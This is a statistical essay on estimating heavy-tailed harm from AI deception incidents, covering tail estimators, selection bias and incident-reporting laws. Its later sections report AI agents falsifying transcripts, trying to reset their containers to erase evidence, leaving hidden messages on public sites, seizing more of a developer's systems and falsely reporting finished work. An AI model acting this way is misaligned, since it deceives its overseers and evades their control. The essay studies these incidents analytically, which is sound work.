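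## What a small and selective record can show about a tail

Researchers could estimate a tail exponent for data breaches because every breach in their data came with a count of stolen records. Reports of AI deception rarely include a comparable number, and the usual methods for estimating a tail don't work without one.

### How to estimate a tail

The first step is to choose a threshold, because a power law usually describes only the largest values. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a threshold that is too low biases the estimate by including ordinary events that follow some other curve, while one that is too high discards useful data. They choose the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the observed and fitted survival curves. On artificial data designed to make the choice difficult, the method worked well with about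 1,000 or more values above the threshold.

The next step is to estimate the exponent. For n losses s₁ to sₙ above a threshold u, the Hill estimator is

α ≈ n / [ln(s₁/u) + ln(s₂/u) + … + ln(sₙ/u)]

Take a threshold of $10,000 and losses of $20,000, $40,000, $80,000 and $160,000. The logarithms add up to 6.93, so α is about 4/6.93, or 0.58. The standard error is roughly α/√n, which is 0.29 here, so four losses can't establish whether the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50. (Their own exponent is that of the density, which is one larger.)

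An analyst who doesn't want to assume a Pareto can fit a generalised Pareto distribution by finding the shape ξ and scale β that make the observed excesses over the threshold most probable. This allows for a cap on harm, since ξ can be negative, but it estimates the shape less precisely than a Pareto fit would. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n in large samples. By that formula, an estimate of 0.5 from 20 losses has a 95% range from −0.16 to 1.16, which includes negative values, where harm has a cap, and values above 1, where mean harm is infinite.

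The last step is to check whether another distribution fits as well. Clauset and colleagues calculate how probable the data would be under the best-fitting power law and under the best-fitting lognormal, then test whether the ratio of the two is larger than chance could explain. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 real data sets they studied. With 9,101 terrorist attacks, 547 of them above the threshold, they could exclude an exponential tail but not a lognormal one. They couldn't confidently exclude either for 211 American blackouts, of which 59 were above the threshold. They warn that two curves that fit the same data equally well can give very different probabilities for events larger than any in the data.

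These methods require numerical losses. The Hill estimator uses the ratios between losses and the generalised Pareto uses the differences, but an ordinal scale gives only their order. An analyst could use that order to set a threshold, for example by keeping the worst tenth of incidents, but could not then check whether the curve fits.

The MIT tracker's financial ratings can't establish whether mean severity is finite, because that depends on how much worse each level is than the one below. Ten of the tracker's 1,498 incidents are at level 5. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, level 5 starts at 10,000 times level 1, and ten incidents there imply an α of about 0.54. If each level is only twice as bad, level 5 starts at 16 times level 1, and the implied α is about 1.8. The mean is infinite in the first case (unless severity is capped) and finite in the second.

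There is even less data on AI deception. METR's catalogue gives no losses, and the only dollar figure among the harms described from X is from a case in which a stranger deceived the agent.

### Three calculations from counts

Counts are easier to come by than losses. How much could they show if the incidents were a random sample?

If severity follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, one incident in 1,000 exceeds 1,000 times the minimum, which would be $1 million if the smallest loss is $1,000. A sample of 44 incidents, the size of METR's catalogue, contains none that large with probability

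0.999⁴⁴ ≈ 96%

If severity follows the Pareto, the chance of seeing at least one very large incident among 698, the number found on X, is about 50%. Under a thin tail, such an incident would practically never occur. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely and then saw no very large incident would still give the Pareto a probability of 49% after 44 incidents and 33% after 698.

A random sample of 698 incidents would be more informative about heavier tails. With α = 0.5 and no cap, the chance of seeing no incident above 1,000 times the minimum is less than one in a billion. So 698 incidents could be enough to test for a tail that heavy, but almost none has a measured loss, so nobody knows how many exceeded 1,000 times the minimum.

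The second calculation concerns catastrophes, which people would probably recognise without a dollar figure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found none among 698 incidents. If each incident independently has a probability p of being catastrophic, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁶⁹⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.43%. At 95% confidence, the data are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.43%. At that upper limit, a month like July 2026, with a little over 300 incidents, would bring about 1.3 catastrophes on average. Few people believe the rate is anywhere near that high, but they base that belief on something other than these 698 cases.

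The incidents aren't fully independent either, since many involve the same few models and tools. If they came in groups of five that shared a cause, there would be about 140 independent cases and the limit would rise to 2.1%.

The third calculation uses Anthropic's scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four severe cases. If such cases occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 4 gives a 95% range of about 1 to 10 for the expected number. This is a rate of between one in 440 million transcripts and one in 47 million. The range is probably too narrow, because all four cases came from one outside company's misconfigured tests and so may not be independent. If they count as one event, the range is about 0.03 to 5.6 events. Neither range allows for incidents that the scan missed.

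Anthropic also reviewed only transcripts that showed signs of internet access, not signs of deception, so it could easily have missed an agent that falsely reported a finished backup. The transcripts came from security research, other tests, training and similar sources, and in the four severe cases the models had been told to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its tests suggest that the security filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The scan therefore gives a rate of break-ins under unusual conditions, which could be far above or below the rate of severe deception in customer use.

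### The direction of each selection effect

A biased sample can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Suppose an incident's chance of being recorded is proportional to s^γ, where s is its severity. If severities follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the recorded severities follow one with exponent α − γ. If an incident with ten times the harm is twice as likely to be recorded, γ is about 0.3, and a true exponent of 1.2 looks like 0.9, which makes a finite mean appear infinite. If the larger incident is half as likely to be recorded, a true exponent of 0.9 looks like 1.2. The distortion stops at severities where nearly every incident is recorded, because the chance can't rise above 100%.

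*Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also warns that biased data collection can make data look like a power law when the underlying process doesn't produce one.

News coverage tends to make the tail look heavier. Journalists report a deleted company database but not the many false claims that a program works, so severe harms make up too large a share of any incident database built from news. This bias applies only to harms that make a good story, and a technical incident that does a lot of damage but has no obvious victim may get no coverage.

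It is less clear which way posts on X bias the record. People post striking transcripts, but these may involve little harm, as when an agent confesses to inventing data. This inflates behavioural severity more than harm severity. The posts probably understate harm, because confidentiality keeps many professional users from posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that X over-represents technology professionals and may miss uses in healthcare, education and government. A false report in a hospital could do more damage than one in a hobbyist's code, so a record that omits hospitals probably has too thin a tail.

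Disclosure by companies probably makes the tail look thinner too, because admitting a serious incident carries more legal and commercial risk than admitting a minor one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a minor incident that Anthropic reported itself, in which its model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Nobody processed the applications. A US senator's letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases, cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". One anonymous remark doesn't establish how many there were or how bad they were. Companies can't hide everything, since an outside victim may go public first, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

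The direction of the bias is clearest for successful deception. If nobody ever discovers an agent's lie, no journalist, user or company can report it. This partly explains METR's finding that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its incidents.

The missing cases could account for far more harm than their number suggests. If people discover 990 of 1,000 incidents, with an average loss of $10,000, and the other ten cost $5 million each, the record includes 99% of the incidents but only about 17% of the harm ($9.9 million of $59.9 million). Such a gap is plausible because hidden harm has longer to grow, and the agents best at hiding may also be the most capable of doing damage. In the letter, the senator also asks why OpenAI did not spot almost 20,000 hidden messages that its agents left on public sites within a few weeks, though those messages did eventually come to light.

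This argument is weaker for very large harms, because they leave traces such as missing money or a hospital that can't open its records. Someone would notice the loss even if the lie behind it stayed hidden. But they might blame a hacker, a careless employee or bad luck, and the event would enter some other database. So undetected deception can plausibly hide many losses of thousands or millions of dollars, but a hidden catastrophe is much less likely.

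### Why a rising maximum is ambiguous

The worst incidents on record became worse during 2026. One would expect this if incidents were becoming more harmful, but also if they were only becoming more numerous. When the distribution of severity is fixed, every incident is equally likely to be the worst. If 1,000 new incidents follow 100 old ones, the worst incident overall will be among the new ones 91% of the time, whatever the shape of the tail.

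The size of the increase doesn't settle the matter either. The table below compares a fixed Pareto distribution (α = 1, minimum $1,000) with an exponential distribution whose scale grows between the two periods so that the typical largest losses match.

| | Fixed Pareto | Exponential with a growing scale |
|---|---|---|
| Typical largest of the first 100 losses | $145,000 | $145,000 |
| Typical largest of the next 1,000 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
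| Median loss in the first period | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Median loss in the second period | $2,000 | $138,000 |

Someone who saw only the two largest losses couldn't tell a fixed Pareto distribution from a growing exponential one. But the median loss stays the same under the Pareto and grows almost sevenfold under the exponential. Most incidents on X still caused no significant harm in July 2026, which fits the fixed heavy tail better. However, the overall median would also barely move if harm were growing quickly only among the few agents with wide access.

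It is similarly hard to tell whether concealment changed during 2026. METR found in spring that none of its catalogued agents had taken effective steps to erase evidence from logs. In July, agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. If each of METR's 44 cases had carried a 7% chance of something similar, the chance of finding none would have been only about 4%, which suggests that something changed. But the rate among all the agents OpenAI launched was probably under 0.5%, and at that rate the chance of finding none in 44 cases would be at least 80%. Neither comparison is really fair, because METR's cases were selected for misbehavior rather than drawn at random from all agents.

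The two findings also concern different acts. The July agents could falsify new entries in a transcript, but as far as the investigators could tell, they had found no way to erase old ones by 13 July. Some tried to trigger a reset of their container, which would have wiped their recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues are fairly confident that these attempts failed, though a successful reset would have removed some of the evidence, and agents took over more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Strictly speaking, METR's finding may still have been true in mid-July.

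Some evidence suggests a real change. At least 20% of the agents in the July data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and they shared methods. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. That suggests that working as a group is a new source of severity, and that the July data isn't just a larger sample of the same kind of incident. But OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before METR's June update, and outsiders didn't know. Part of the apparent jump between spring and July therefore comes from people outside OpenAI being able to see more.

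### The data that would separate the explanations

Four kinds of data would help most:

- Dollar losses, for ordinary incidents as well as the worst ones, would show whether the median is rising along with the maximum.
- The value of what each agent could reach would show where growth comes from. If agents keep destroying the same fraction of what they can reach while losses rise, access is driving the increase.
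- The time from the start of an incident to its discovery would show whether incidents that stay hidden longer do more harm. It would also help to estimate how many are still hidden. If half of all incidents take more than three months to surface, the true number for the latest quarter is at least double the recorded one.
- Counts of use would separate more incidents from worse ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that estimating a model's tendency to scheme requires the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not.

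The amount of data needed is realistic. Estimating an exponent near 1 to within 0.2, at 95% confidence, takes about 100 losses above the threshold. If the threshold keeps the worst tenth of incidents, that means about 1,000 incidents with dollar values. The Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 1,600 incidents in the first seven months of 2026. Telling a Pareto from a lognormal would take much more data.

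### What reporting rules and investigations would supply

Existing rules would supply little of this. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That attack was one of the two most damaging cases of 2026, and a record that omits it would be of little use for estimating a tail.

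Tail estimation discards small events anyway, so a high threshold is a problem only when almost nothing exceeds it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its reportable incidents also include a loss of control that injures someone. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report, and that the state's public records law won't apply to the reports. Officials may therefore hold data that outside statisticians can't analyse.

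The EU requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the case. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds a similar gap in American state laws, which don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. Without the original logs, nobody can later work out what an agent could reach or how long it went unnoticed.

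Federal rules are less settled. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and an official is designing the process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the same month. A House bill from June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but those capabilities may not have caused any loss. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

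Independent investigations would fill different gaps. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says investigators would need the models, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of training data. Such an investigation could establish whether an agent meant to deceive and how often similar behaviour had occurred in training, which would help with classification and counts of use. It would take weeks or months, so it suits a handful of severe cases. It would not be enough to estimate the cost of the damage. Companies would still choose whether to cooperate, so Fortune (2026) calls for a regulator that can compel them to hand over evidence. It quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who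 said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited this one.

Even a strong regulator of the largest developers would miss some agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on openly available models too. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used such models, running on local machines, to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Harm from a worm can compound, and a model on someone's own computer sends no transcripts to a developer. If such an agent deceived its owner, the only record would be on the owner's machine, where the agent might be able to change it.
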